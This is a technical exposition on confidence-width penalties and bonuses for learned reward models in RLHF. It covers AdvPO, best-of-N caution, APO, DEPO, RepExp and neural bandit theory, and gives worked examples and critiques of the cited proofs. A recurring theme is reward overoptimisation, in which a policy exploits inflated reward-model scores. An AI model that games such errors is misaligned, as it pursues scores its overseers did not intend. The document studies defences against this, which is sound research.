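Zhang and colleagues derive this form for their training method, AdvPO, with the average embedding of the reference responses in place of v. The penalty is the projection of h − v onto g, the direction in which the policy as a whole has moved, under the inner product defined by Λ⁻¹. It is largest for responses that lie farthest in that direction.

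Suppose the policy in the example now gives (1, 1) three times out of four and (1, −1) otherwise. Its average embedding is (1, 0.5), so g = (0, 0.5). Responses at (1, 1) get a penalty of 0.71B, while those at (1, −1) get a bonus of 0.71B because they move the average back toward (1, 0). The average penalty is 0.35B, which equals B × width(g). Separate penalties would still subtract 0.71B from the reward of every response.

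Zhang and colleagues state as a lemma that the shared penalty is less conservative than separate penalties. This follows from Jensen's inequality if both versions use the same matrix, reference and multiplier. But developers tune the multiplier, and they could make separate penalties less conservative by choosing a smaller one. Whatever the multiplier, separate penalties discourage every unfamiliar response, while a shared penalty discourages a consistent shift in an unfamiliar direction but allows variety around the reference.

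Under a linear reward, tolerating shifts that cancel in the average embedding is harmless, because they also cancel in the policy's average fitted reward and the policy gains nothing by exploiting them. This is no longer true if a feature's effect depends on the prompt in a way the embedding does not capture. Suppose extra detail helps with medical questions and hurts with casual ones, but the features contain only a general measure of detail. Adding detail to one kind of answer and removing it from the other leaves the average unchanged. The shared penalty is then zero even if both changes are mistakes, whereas separate penalties apply to both.

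Separate penalties are also simpler to use. Each response has a fixed penalised score, which any reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise and best-of-n sampling can use directly. The shared penalty changes whenever the policy changes, and developers have to estimate g from samples. Even if the policy's true average equals v, sampling noise would give the g estimated from a batch of 64 responses a width about one eighth that of a typical response. With a batch of one, the shared penalty becomes the separate penalty.

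The proof also works for separate penalties, but the guarantee is weaker by Jensen's inequality: the loss is at most 2B times the average width of the best policy's responses. Liu, Lu and Sun use separate lower bounds for best-of-n sampling and prove that the loss shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. Their theorem contains the width of the average embedding, although the usual argument for separate penalties gives only the average of the widths.

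A further test used real responses, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model scoring the selected answers. Subtracting the margin raised the gold score by between 0.7% and 2.2%, depending on the number of candidates. It did not prevent overoptimisation, because the gold score still fell by about 50 points as the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, with or without the margin subtracted.

### Relaxing the premises

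The proof uses linearity only in its last step, so the ellipsoid can be replaced with any set of reward functions that contains the true one with probability 1 − δ. If the chosen policy has the best worst-case improvement over a reference policy across that set, its loss is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values that functions in the set give for π\*'s improvement over the reference. Latham and Moharrami credit the FREEHAND algorithm of Zhan and colleagues (2023) with extending the earlier guarantees to a broader class of reward functions and types of feedback. A linear reward gives a formula for the worst case, but for a neural network there is usually no practical way to search such a set exactly.

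Zhu and colleagues also analyse smooth nonlinear rewards. They replace the embedding with the gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters, and add a term to the squared radius proportional to the reward's maximum curvature. That term does not shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave open how to remove it. They also evaluate the gradients at the unknown true parameters, so a developer could not compute these widths exactly.

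A KL penalty is easier to include. Xiong and colleagues (2023) studied the objective J(π) − β × KL(π‖π₀), which is closer to the one used in practice. The KL term does not depend on the unknown weights, so it cancels wherever the proof compares true and worst-case values for the same policy. The bound keeps its form, with π\* now the best policy for the penalised objective. Since that policy stays closer to π₀, the data probably cover it better. For any fixed w, the best policy has an explicit formula:

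π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(wᵀh(x, y)/β).

Latham and Moharrami adopt from Xiong and colleagues the assumption that an oracle can compute this policy exactly.

When two groups of labellers judge the same pairs, the policy can be required to maximise one group's reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the other group's average reward at or above a threshold. Each group gets its own confidence ellipsoid. The chance that at least one ellipsoid fails to contain its group's true reward parameters is at most the sum of the two separate chances, even if the groups' labels depend on one another. If the second group's average fitted reward, minus the policy-level margin, exceeds the threshold, the policy meets that group's requirement with high probability.

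In this application, the threshold has no meaning unless the second group's rewards have a fixed zero point, which comparisons cannot provide. Latham and Moharrami therefore require the threshold and the rewards to use the same calibrated scale. They note that a minimum improvement over the starting policy would avoid the problem, although it would be a different requirement.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, study best-of-N sampling in a model simple enough for exact calculation. Each response is a vector drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The true reward is linear and depends only on the vector's component in a subspace V. The learned reward is correct within V but also depends on directions outside it. If this spurious part of the learned reward varies as much as the true reward, ordinary best-of-N sampling achieves 71% of the highest possible expected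 reward. The shortfall grows as √(log N).

The pessimistic rule multiplies each response's distance from V by a fixed multiplier and subtracts the result from the response's score. If the multiplier is at least the length of the spurious weights, the penalised score never exceeds the true reward. The expected loss is then at most the multiplier times the average distance of a response from V, for any N. The penalty is closely related to the elliptical width, because √λ × width(h) tends to the distance of h from the span of the training features as λ tends to zero.

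The proof seems to require that the parts of a response inside and outside V be uncorrelated. The factor of √(2/π) in the formula for the average distance is correct only if there is a single direction outside V, though replacing it with 1 gives a valid bound. The paper describes its setting as a simplified abstraction. In that setting, the true reward of ordinary best-of-N sampling keeps rising with N, so the analysis does not reproduce the decline that the method is meant to prevent.

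The guarantee can also require a very large N to be useful. Suppose every direction has variance 1 and the true and spurious weight vectors both have length 1. The pessimistic bound then falls below the ordinary method's loss at about N = 190 if one direction lies outside V, but only when N exceeds 10²⁴ if ten do.

The practical version, called caution, estimates unfamiliarity by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy with 512 candidate responses from 71.5% to 81.1%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response gave 80.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding unusual answers, which is sensible when the model usually gets the problem right but would be less useful when the best answers are rare.

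### Is the guarantee empty for language models?

The main objection to the theorem is that its radius is far too large for a real reward model. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 evenly spread comparisons, even the smaller theoretical radius was about 1,200. But any two permitted weight vectors, each of length at most 2, are at most about 20 apart in the units of Λ. The confidence set therefore contains every permitted weight vector, and the comparisons do not affect the worst case.

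If v is the average embedding of the starting policy, any policy with a different average embedding is worse than the starting policy under some permitted weights. The pessimistic choice is therefore to keep the starting policy or move to one with the same average embedding. The guarantee that training does no harm holds only because training leaves the expected reward unchanged.

A better method might not avoid this problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the number of comparisons n exceeds a constant times dc², where c is the largest coverage coefficient allowed, every method has some instance on which its loss is at least a constant times c√(d/n). Pessimism's bound depends on c, d and n in the same way, but it also contains the factor 1/γ for large reward gaps. In the example, c is 64 for a difference of length 1, so if the constant in the condition on n were 1, the result would apply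 only above about 17 million comparisons. The result doesn't settle whether another method could do better on smaller datasets.

Defenders of the penalty can reply that the theory identifies its form even if it gets the size wrong. The derivation shows that the penalty should be proportional to the width rather than its square, the matrix should sum embedding differences, and developers should measure the width from a reference, which leaves only the multiplier to tune. In the example with four responses, a multiplier of 0.6 was enough to select the best one, although the true weights were 2.2 away from the estimate.

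The proof shows how much protection a smaller number keeps. With a penalty coefficient b below the radius B, the loss is at most

(B + b) × width(h̄(π\*) − v) + (B − b) × width(h̄(π̂) − v).

Setting b = 0 gives the bound for maximum likelihood, and setting b = B gives the pessimistic bound. Zhang and colleagues' largest multiplier, 3.9, would reduce the coefficient of the second width only from 1,200 to about 1,196, so a penalty of that size provides almost no protection in the worst case.

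The reply is therefore convincing only if real errors are much smaller than the worst case. The proof requires the margin to hold only for the chosen policy, whose fitted reward must exceed its true reward by no more than b × width(h̄(π̂) − v). A single-digit coefficient could be enough for a direction fixed in advance, but an optimiser favours directions in which the fitted reward is too high. The required b depends on how closely the policy's movement follows the errors in ŵ, which the theorem does not determine.

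## The width as an exploration bonus

When developers can still buy labels, exploration methods add a multiple of the confidence interval's width to the predicted reward. This approach, called optimism, acts on the highest reward that the confidence set allows. It favors responses with wide intervals because such a response may be better than anything in the data, and a label would help show whether it is. If the dataset is fixed, a wide interval is a risk to the policy trained on it, because the response's high score may be a mistake that no further data will correct.

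Suppose a learner picks the response h with the highest value of ŵᵀh + B × width(h) and then receives a rating of it. If the true weights lie in the confidence set, that value is at least the true reward of the best response h\*, and it exceeds the true reward of h by at most 2B × width(h). So

w\*ᵀh\* − w\*ᵀh ≤ 2B × width(h).

This bound contains the width of the response just chosen, whereas the pessimistic bound contained the width of the best policy, which a fixed dataset cannot change. Rating the chosen response shrinks its width. By the rank-one update, one rating at h changes its squared width from s to s/(1 + s), so a width of 10 falls to just under 1, while a width of 0.10 falls only to 0.0995. Large mistakes are possible only where the width is large, and the rating that follows each one reduces that width. If embeddings have length at most 1 and λ = 1, the widths of T successive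 choices average at most √(2d log(1 + T/d)/T), which is 0.23 for 512 dimensions and 100,000 ratings.

A comparison narrows the margin less. When the width is computed from the Hessian, a new label reduces the squared width s to s/(1 + cs), where c is the variance of the label. A width of 1 falls to 0.89 if the two responses have equal rewards, but only to 0.997 if their rewards differ by 5.

The same change of sign works without an ellipsoid. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei et al., 2024) fits the reward by minimising the usual log-loss minus a multiple of the value that the best policy would achieve under that reward. The multiple is positive when new labels can be collected and negative when they cannot. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the method therefore favours one under which the best policy's value is high in the first case and low in the second.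 The paper requires the average reward under a fixed policy to be zero, which prevents the method from raising every reward.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The simplest way to explore using the width is to ignore the predicted reward and ask labellers about the widest pairs, as Das and colleagues do in Active Preference Optimization (APO). They motivate the method with an example in which random selection fails. Each of N prompts has two responses. The better response's features minus the worse one's are (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where the difference is (−½, √3/2). The true weights point along (½, √3/2), so the reward gap is the same for every prompt. If labellers judge far fewer than N randomly chosen prompts, they will probably never see the odd one. The fitted weights then point along (1, 0), and the policy chooses the worse response to the odd prompt.

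Choosing by width avoids this. With λ = 1, after one label on an ordinary prompt, the width is 0.71 for the other ordinary pairs and 0.94 for the odd one, so the odd prompt is labeled next.

Random selection looks bad in this example because Das and colleagues measure loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all N prompts, its loss is tiny. Their guarantee for APO does not help in this example either. It contains the factor √(κ/T), where T is the number of labels and κ is the inverse curvature. The example's reward gaps are so large that κ is about N², so the factor exceeds √N when there are fewer than N labels.

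The tested version of APO keeps the encoder fixed and computes unweighted widths for a pool of existing pairs. It labels the widest pairs in batches and takes gradient steps on the linear head after each batch. In one experiment, the features came from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, and a sentiment classifier labeled pairs from a pool of 5,000. A reward model trained on 5% of the pool chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Policies trained against the APO reward model with 10% of the labels beat policies trained against the best reward model from random sampling by 60 to 40.

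The second experiment used Gemma 2B and the Anthropic dialogues, with another reward model as the judge, and gave the same 60 to 40 result. However, Das and colleagues had filled more than half of this pool with pairs whose rewards differed by at most 1, to make selection matter.

The theorem does not cover these runs. It assumes an exact refit after every label, a final reward that averages all past estimates, and a policy that picks the best response from a list. The experiments used batches, the latest estimate and PPO.

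APO can also waste labels because it updates Λ only after each batch. If the pool contains twenty near-copies of the widest pair, one batch can include all twenty. With its λ of 0.00001, a difference of length 1 in a direction with no labeled data has a width of 316, and a single label would reduce the width of every copy to about 1. Since the unweighted width does not depend on the labels' values, the algorithm could update Λ after each pick without waiting for the label.

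Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to choosing by width alone. A wide interval for the reward gap needs no label if it lies entirely above zero, because the preferred response is already clear. A narrower interval that crosses zero does need one. Their rule picks the pair with the highest value of

multiplier × width(u) − |ŵᵀu|.

They compare the two rules on a problem with d independent traits, where the reward gap is ε for one trait and 1 for the rest. The width rule spreads labels almost evenly across traits and needs about d/ε² of them, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 traits and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In tests on the Anthropic dialogues with a frozen Gemma 2 encoder, their rule gave higher accuracy than APO and four other methods, averaged over 50 runs. It also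 chose better responses from sets of eight according to two judge models, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

They aim to get the sign of every gap right. Training a policy that trades one trait against another also requires the sizes of the gaps. In the earlier example of polite and insulting responses, labellers had settled the sign but not the size, and this rule would stop collecting labels on politeness. The width rule is therefore less wasteful for training a policy than for predicting preferences.

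### When earlier labels decide what comes next

Suppose a learner rates two kinds of response once each and then rates only the kind that scored higher. If a kind's first rating is too low by chance, it gets no more ratings and its low estimate stands. If its first rating is too high by chance, further ratings bring the estimate down. Estimates are therefore too low on average, although each rating is unbiased.

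LinUCB's original proof did not account for this dependence of later choices on earlier noise. The self-normalised bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues holds despite the dependence, because it requires only that the learner choose each embedding before the noise in its rating occurs.

This protection makes the intervals wider. According to *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (2022), a radius of √(2 log(k/δ)) is enough for k candidates when queries ignore earlier answers, and intervals for adaptive queries are weaker by a factor of √d. For 1,000 candidates, 512 dimensions, 10,000 ratings, unit noise and λ = 1, the 95% radius is 4.5 for non-adaptive queries, while the self-normalised radius is about 39 before adding its ridge term. Better proofs cannot remove the extra width in general. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) gives a lower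 bound on the width of any interval that is valid for adaptively collected data, even in a single direction. *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues, 2026) cites Lattimore's (2023) result that the continuous-time counterpart of the self-normalised bound cannot be improved for general adaptive data.

Zhao and Jun use a logistic bound that is sharper than that of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues but requires non-adaptive data. The more theoretical of their two algorithms therefore ends by collecting a new label for every pair it has already queried. Zhao and Jun mistakenly believe that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' bound also requires non-adaptive data.

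APO as Das and colleagues ran it does not need the self-normalised bound. Its features, pool and unweighted widths are fixed in advance, so the pairs it will choose can be listed before any labels arrive. The Hessian version in their theorem needs such a bound because its weights depend on past labels.

### A bonus in online preference training

Earlier labels matter much more when the policy writes the responses that people compare. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a width to this kind of training. Its method, DEPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO treats β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] as the reward of a response and fits the policy to the comparisons.

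DEPO represents each response by the average of its last-layer hidden states in the frozen starting model, randomly projected to 512 dimensions. It computes Λ from the embedding differences of all pairs compared so far. In theory, the bonus is the expected value of σ(estimated reward gap + B × width), with one response drawn from the policy being trained. The policy can raise this bonus by giving more probability to responses in unfamiliar directions.

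The version they ran changes both the multiplier and the expectation. The multiplier is 0.02 divided by the median width, so a typical pair gets a bonus of about 0.02. Stored pairs replace fresh samples, so the policy can no longer change the widths in the sum. The width only rescales the push that each stored response receives, by at most about 2% for a typical pair and 22% for one with ten times the median width. The rescaling generally favours responses whose probability has fallen since the start of training, which fits the aim of not abandoning them too early, but it is a weak form of exploration.

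The table shows results, in percent, after three rounds of training. XPO and POPO are other exploration methods built on DPO. The first two columns are for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the coding columns are for a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion.

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval | Coding, easy | Coding, medium | Coding, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
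| XPO | 72.9 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO leads in every column, but the width changes typical updates by 2%, so it seems unlikely to explain a gain of four points on easy coding problems. Zhang, Tang and colleagues did not report a run that removed only the width. The same model supplied the training preferences and judged the win rate on held-out prompts, so overoptimisation could not show up in the win rate.

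The DEPO paper also reports that DEPO's comparisons cover more directions, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum against 73% for DPO. In the same table, the ten largest directions account for 59% of the total variation. By the paper's formula, that would limit the effective dimension to about 29 out of 512, or 6%, so the reported effective dimension and the 59% figure cannot both be right.

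The theorem covers only the idealised update. It assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and belongs to a finite set of candidates, and it uses the full confidence radius. The proof relies on the self-normalised bound because the policy generates later pairs after learning from earlier labels. In the worst case, the exploration part of the total loss over T rounds grows as d√T, ignoring logarithms and a factor exponential in the length of the weights. For diverse data the bound is √(dT/γ), where γ is the least average squared variation in any direction. But the theorem also assumes that embedding differences have length at most 1, which limits γ to at most 1/d, so the bound for diverse data improves on the worst case by at most logarithmic factors.

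### Varied answers for a verifier

RepExp, the method of Tuyls and colleagues, uses the width without a reward model. When a language model has written thousands of answers to one problem and a program or an expert can check only a few, RepExp selects which ones to check. It starts with a random answer, then repeatedly adds the one with the largest width relative to those already selected. Λ is therefore computed from the selected answers rather than a training set, and the width measures how novel an answer is compared with them. The features are again averaged hidden states of the language model, which worked more than twice as efficiently as the hidden state at the last token.

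For a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, RepExp improved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than 50% on two mathematics benchmarks, a coding benchmark and an arithmetic game. It did not help the weakest models and sometimes harmed them. It also did not help when answers were sampled at high temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words. Tuyls and colleagues suspect this is because incoherent answers look novel without being correct. In a test on protein sequences that used predicted structure in place of laboratory work, RepExp reduced the average number of checks from 240 to 6.7.

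They also added 0.01 times the squared width to the reward in GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces responses that score above their group's average. Each group had eight responses to one problem, and the frozen base model supplied the features. Once the group's mean embedding is subtracted, eight quite different responses would each have a squared width of about 7/8 if λ is small, so the bonus would favour none of them. If two were identical, those two would have about 3/8 each, so the bonus mainly discourages repetition within the group.

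On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the resulting model solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a model trained with ordinary GRPO did with 256. Tuyls and colleagues gave no bonus when all eight answers were wrong, because they found it hurt performance. In such a group, only novelty would distinguish one wrong answer from another. They did not prove a theorem for RepExp, which simplifies an algorithm that Foster and colleagues (2025) analysed in a linear setting with frozen features.

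### From bonuses to penalties

A bonus can work even when its multiplier is far too small for a valid confidence set, so successful exploration is not evidence that the multiplier times the width bounds the error. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that LinUCB's average loss tends to zero for any fixed positive multiplier if the set of available choices has a smoothly curved boundary, like a ball. On such a set, any change in the weights moves the best choice a little, so even a small bonus makes the algorithm try every direction. In their experiments on a ball, the total loss grew only as √T even though the ellipsoid excluded the true weights in most rounds. A finite list of responses is more like a polygon, where the best choice stays at one corner until the weights change a lot, and a small bonus can leave the algorithm stuck at the wrong corner.

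Mistakes in the width also do less harm during exploration. If a harmless response has a large width, a learner wastes a label on it and the width shrinks, whereas a penalty on the same response lasts throughout training. If a response has a small width and a score that is much too high, an exploring policy will produce it anyway, and labellers can then correct the score, which they can't do when a policy is trained on fixed data.

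The width can be a useful exploration bonus if it finds new behaviour, but to be a useful penalty it has to find wrong scores. Incoherent text is novel, which would be a good reason to penalise it, but a bonus for that novelty wastes RepExp's checks. RepExp loses little by passing over a fluent, familiar-looking answer that the reward model overrates, whereas catching such answers is the main purpose of a penalty. APO comes closest to testing the width on a reward model, but it measured accuracy on held-out pairs, not whether the responses with the largest widths were the ones with inflated scores.

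## Last-layer features versus gradients of the whole network

A reward model can score a response incorrectly because its head has the wrong weights, or because its earlier layers compute an embedding that leaves out important information. The elliptical width accounts only for errors in the head. A more complete version replaces the embedding with full-gradient features, the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to every network parameter. Bandit researchers developed both versions before anyone applied them to reward models, and they also proved the theorem usually cited to justify last-layer widths.

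### Neural-linear methods

Linear bandit algorithms measure uncertainty well but can't represent complicated rewards, while neural networks have the opposite strengths. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) tested a combination of the two called Neural Linear, which builds on 2015 work by Snoek and colleagues. A network learns to predict rewards. Instead of using the network's output weights, the algorithm fits a Bayesian linear regression that predicts rewards from the values in the last hidden layer. To choose an action, it uses Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the regression's posterior and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights.

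The researchers updated the regression after every observation but retrained the network only after a batch of observations. After each retraining, they recomputed the features of all past observations and refitted the regression.

Riquelme and colleagues compared Neural Linear with many other approximate Bayesian methods, and none was best on every problem. Dropout, random noise and bootstrapping (training several networks on different samples of the data) helped on some tasks but failed on difficult synthetic exploration problems. Methods that learned features and uncertainty together often had to make decisions before either had converged. Neural Linear avoided this difficulty because its regression is exact for the network's current features. Riquelme and colleagues also found it robust and easy to tune.

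A reward-model penalty keeps the split between features and head, but the features are no longer retrained, so new observations never correct features that miss relevant information. The bandit results are therefore only weak evidence for the penalty.

### NeuralUCB

Zhou, Li and Gu (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, wanted a guarantee for neural networks, which earlier neural-linear work had not provided. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, computes the width from full-gradient features. Let f(x; θ) be the predicted reward, g(x; θ) its gradient with respect to all the parameters θ, and m the number of units in each hidden layer. In each round, the algorithm chooses the action with the highest value of

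f(x; θ) + γ√(gᵀZ⁻¹g/m), where Z = λI + (1/m)Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

It then observes a reward, adds the chosen action's gradient to Z, and retrains the network from its original random starting point. The confidence radius γ has the same main terms as that of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, plus corrections for incomplete training and for the network's departure from linearity.

The proof depends on a property of very wide networks. When m is large, a tiny change in each weight is enough to fit the data, so the gradients barely change during training and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients. Zhou and colleagues show that on the finite set of T × K options that the algorithm will see, with K options in each of T rounds, some parameters θ\* satisfy

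true reward(x) = g(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ\* − θ₀)

exactly, where θ₀ is the starting point. The reward can be any function with values between 0 and 1. The result also requires the neural tangent kernel matrix H to be positive definite. Its entries are, in the limit of infinite width, the scaled inner products of the options' gradients.

A direct application of linear-bandit theory would give a bound that grows with the number of parameters, which would be useless. Zhou and colleagues replace that number with an effective dimension,

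d̃ = log det(I + H/λ)/log(1 + TK/λ),

which is small when a few directions account for most of the variation in the gradients. The total loss over T rounds then grows as d̃√T, ignoring logarithms, provided that the reward is not too complex as measured by H.

The guarantee has two practical weaknesses. First, the lemma behind it requires a network width of at least T⁴K⁴ times a constant and several other factors. For T = 10,000 rounds with K = 2 options each, T⁴K⁴ alone is about 10¹⁷. Second, the effective dimension can grow in proportion to TK, a problem noted in later work on the last-layer version. The bound then exceeds T, the largest possible loss when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

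### Neural-LinUCB and the cost of learned features

That later work is Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. Their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, computes the bonus from the last hidden layer only. It chooses the option with the highest value of

wᵀh(x) + α√(h(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹h(x)),

where h is the network's current embedding and w comes from a ridge regression that updates every round. The network retrains every 100 rounds in their experiments. Unlike Neural Linear, the algorithm does not recompute old features after retraining, so Λ adds up embeddings from different versions of the network.

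| | Neural Linear | NeuralUCB | Neural-LinUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for the uncertainty | last hidden layer | full gradient | last hidden layer |
| How it explores | random draw of weights | bonus | bonus |
| Features of past data after retraining | recomputed | kept | kept |
| Growth of the loss bound, without logarithms | no bound in the original paper | d̃√T | d√T plus a term for representation error |

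The first part of the Neural-LinUCB bound is the usual one for a linear bandit with d features. The term for representation error is, up to logarithms and a constant that measures how smoothly the gradients vary,

L³d^(5/2) × T × ‖r − r̃‖/m^(1/6).

Here L is the number of hidden layers, r lists the true rewards of all the options, r̃ lists the network's predictions, and H⁻¹ defines the norm. For a network of fixed width, this term grows at least in proportion to T unless the representation error shrinks. More data does not remove it, because the data improves only the estimate of the head.

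Xu and colleagues recover a bound that grows as √T, where T is the number of rounds, by assuming that the norm stays bounded and the network's width m is at least T³. Their experiments ran for 15,000 rounds, so this assumption would require a width of about 3 trillion. They used a width of 2,000, which makes m^(1/6) about 3.5. For a reward model with d = 4,096, the factor d^(5/2) is about a billion.

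The theorem also describes a network that learns almost nothing in its earlier layers. It requires a learning rate below a constant divided by d²mnT^(5.5)L⁶log(TK/δ), where n is the number of training steps. With the experiments' settings, the rate would have to be below 10⁻³³ times the constant, but the experiments used 10⁻⁵. Every embedding is exactly zero at initialisation, so if the weights hardly change, the embeddings stay close to zero and the linear term w\*ᵀh contributes almost nothing to the reward. The analysis is therefore a poor guide to the method's main appeal, that the network learns useful features.

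On three classification datasets turned into bandit problems, Neural-LinUCB lost less reward than LinUCB, Neural Linear and NeuralUCB. Xu and colleagues ran NeuralUCB with only the diagonal of the matrix Z, because the full matrix required too much computation. They acknowledge that this may have distorted NeuralUCB's exploration, so the comparison does not establish that last-layer features are better than full gradients.

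A diagonal matrix discards the correlations between features, which can change the width substantially. In the earlier example with 100 training responses at (1, 1), the width of (1, −1) is 1.41 with the full matrix but 0.14 with only its diagonal. All the algorithms also used the same multiplier, 0.02, although gradients and embeddings differ in scale.

### Why the last-layer width is never larger

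For a reward model r(x, y) = wᵀh(x, y), let ψ be the weights of all the earlier layers. The full gradient has two parts:

g = (h, k), with k = Jᵀw.

The embedding h is the gradient of the reward with respect to the head. J is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to ψ, so each entry of k is the rate at which the reward changes with one of the earlier weights.

Build both matrices from the same training examples with the same λ:

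Λ = λI + Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ and Z = λI + Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

For comparisons, hᵢ and gᵢ are the differences between the two responses, and the argument is unchanged. The squared full-gradient width is

gᵀZ⁻¹g = max over u ≠ 0 of (uᵀg)²/(uᵀZu).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (uᵀg)² ≤ (uᵀZu)(gᵀZ⁻¹g), which is an equality when u = Z⁻¹g. Now allow only vectors of the form u = (a, 0), which change the head and leave the earlier layers alone. For these,

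uᵀg = aᵀh and uᵀZu = λ‖a‖² + Σᵢ(aᵀhᵢ)² = aᵀΛa.

The maximum over a is hᵀΛ⁻¹h, the squared last-layer width. A maximum over fewer vectors cannot be larger, so

√(hᵀΛ⁻¹h) ≤ √(gᵀZ⁻¹g).

Here u is again a change to the fitted weights. The full-gradient width covers changes anywhere in the network, whereas the last-layer width covers only changes to the head and so leaves out any uncertainty in the features.

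Inverting Z in blocks gives the exact difference between the squared widths:

gᵀZ⁻¹g − hᵀΛ⁻¹h = (k − k̂)ᵀS⁻¹(k − k̂).

Here k̂ is the value of k that a ridge regression on the training examples would predict from h, and S is the matrix λI + Σᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ minus the part that h explains. The two widths are equal when k = k̂, so the last-layer width is a good substitute if responses with familiar embeddings also depend on the earlier weights in familiar ways.

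A small network shows how this can fail. Suppose a response has two traits, politeness x₁ and the number of invented citations x₂. The embedding is a single number, h = ψ₁x₁ + ψ₂x₂, and the reward is wh. All 100 rated training responses have x = (1, 0). After training, w = 1 and ψ = (1, 0), so invented citations don't affect the reward. With λ = 1, the widths are as follows.

| Response | Embedding | Last-layer width | Full-gradient width |
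|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (1, 0) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Very polite (2, 0) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Polite with an invented citation (1, 1) | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The training data contain no information about ψ₂, whose correct value might be strongly negative. The last-layer width is computed as if ψ₂ were known to be 0, so it is the same for the response with an invented citation as for an ordinary polite one. It also ranks the response with the invented citation as safer than the very polite one, while the full-gradient width ranks it as much riskier. Multiplying every last-layer width by a larger coefficient would not change the order.

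The full-gradient width is also an imperfect standard, because it assumes that the reward is approximately linear in the parameters over the range of plausible values and applies the same λ to every weight. In the small network, doubling ψ₁ and ψ₂ and halving w would leave every reward unchanged but reduce the width for the response with an invented citation from 1.00 to about 0.51.

### The theorem behind AdvPO

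Zhang and colleagues base their last-layer penalty for reward models, AdvPO, on a theorem that they number 3.1. It assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel matrix is positive definite. With probability at least 1 − δ, it then states that

|r\*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ b × width(x, y) + constant.

The proof adapts the lemmas behind Neural-LinUCB. It writes the true reward as

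r\*(x, y) = w\*ᵀh(x, y) + w₀ᵀJ₀(x, y)(ψ\* − ψ₀),

where w₀ and ψ₀ are the initial weights and J₀ is the value of J at initialisation. The linear term leads to b times the width. The remaining term becomes the constant, because the proof bounds both the derivative J₀ and the distance from ψ₀ to ψ\*.

But J₀(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response, and J₀ᵀw₀ is the earlier-layer part k of the full gradient at initialisation. The supposed constant is therefore an upper bound on the uncertainty that the last-layer width leaves out, and the actual error varies between responses.

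Dropping the constant, as Zhang and colleagues do, can therefore rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose that b times the width is 0.2 for response A and 0.1 for response B, while the remaining term is 0 for A and up to 0.5 for B. Adding the common limit of 0.5 to both gives 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, so A appears less certain. Bounding each response separately gives 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, so B is less certain. A theorem with one constant for all responses validly bounds the error, but it does not justify ranking responses by width.

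The constant need not be small. In the lemmas of Xu and colleagues, the distance from ψ₀ to ψ\* shrinks as 1/√m, but the bound on the derivative grows as √m, so their product is at most a multiple of √(dL) times the representation error at any network width. For a 4,096-entry embedding and a 32-layer network, √(dL) is about 360.

The remaining term also affects the radius b. In the simpler case of ratings, let ζᵢ be its value at training example i. The error in the head becomes

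ŵ − w\* = Λ⁻¹(Σᵢ(εᵢ + ζᵢ)hᵢ − λw\*).

The additional error can increase the distance between ŵ and w\*, measured with Λ, by as much as √(Σᵢζᵢ²). If |ζᵢ| is 0.01 at each of 100,000 examples, the increase can reach 3.2, close to Zhang and colleagues' largest multiplier of 3.9. Xu and colleagues include this shift in their confidence bound for the head. The proof of Theorem 3.1 omits it and derives b as if the linear term alone had produced the labels. This omission is separate from the problem caused by summing individual embeddings instead of differences.

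The assumptions are also far from how people build reward models. The lemmas concern networks with random Gaussian weights, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model. In the lemmas, ψ\* is chosen to match the true reward on a finite list of inputs fixed in advance, but a policy keeps generating new responses. Zhang and colleagues defend the wide-network assumption by citing research in which a similar approximation described the fine-tuning of language models well. That makes it more plausible that the reward is nearly linear in all the parameters, which would support using full gradients, but it does not imply that the earlier-layer part is negligible.

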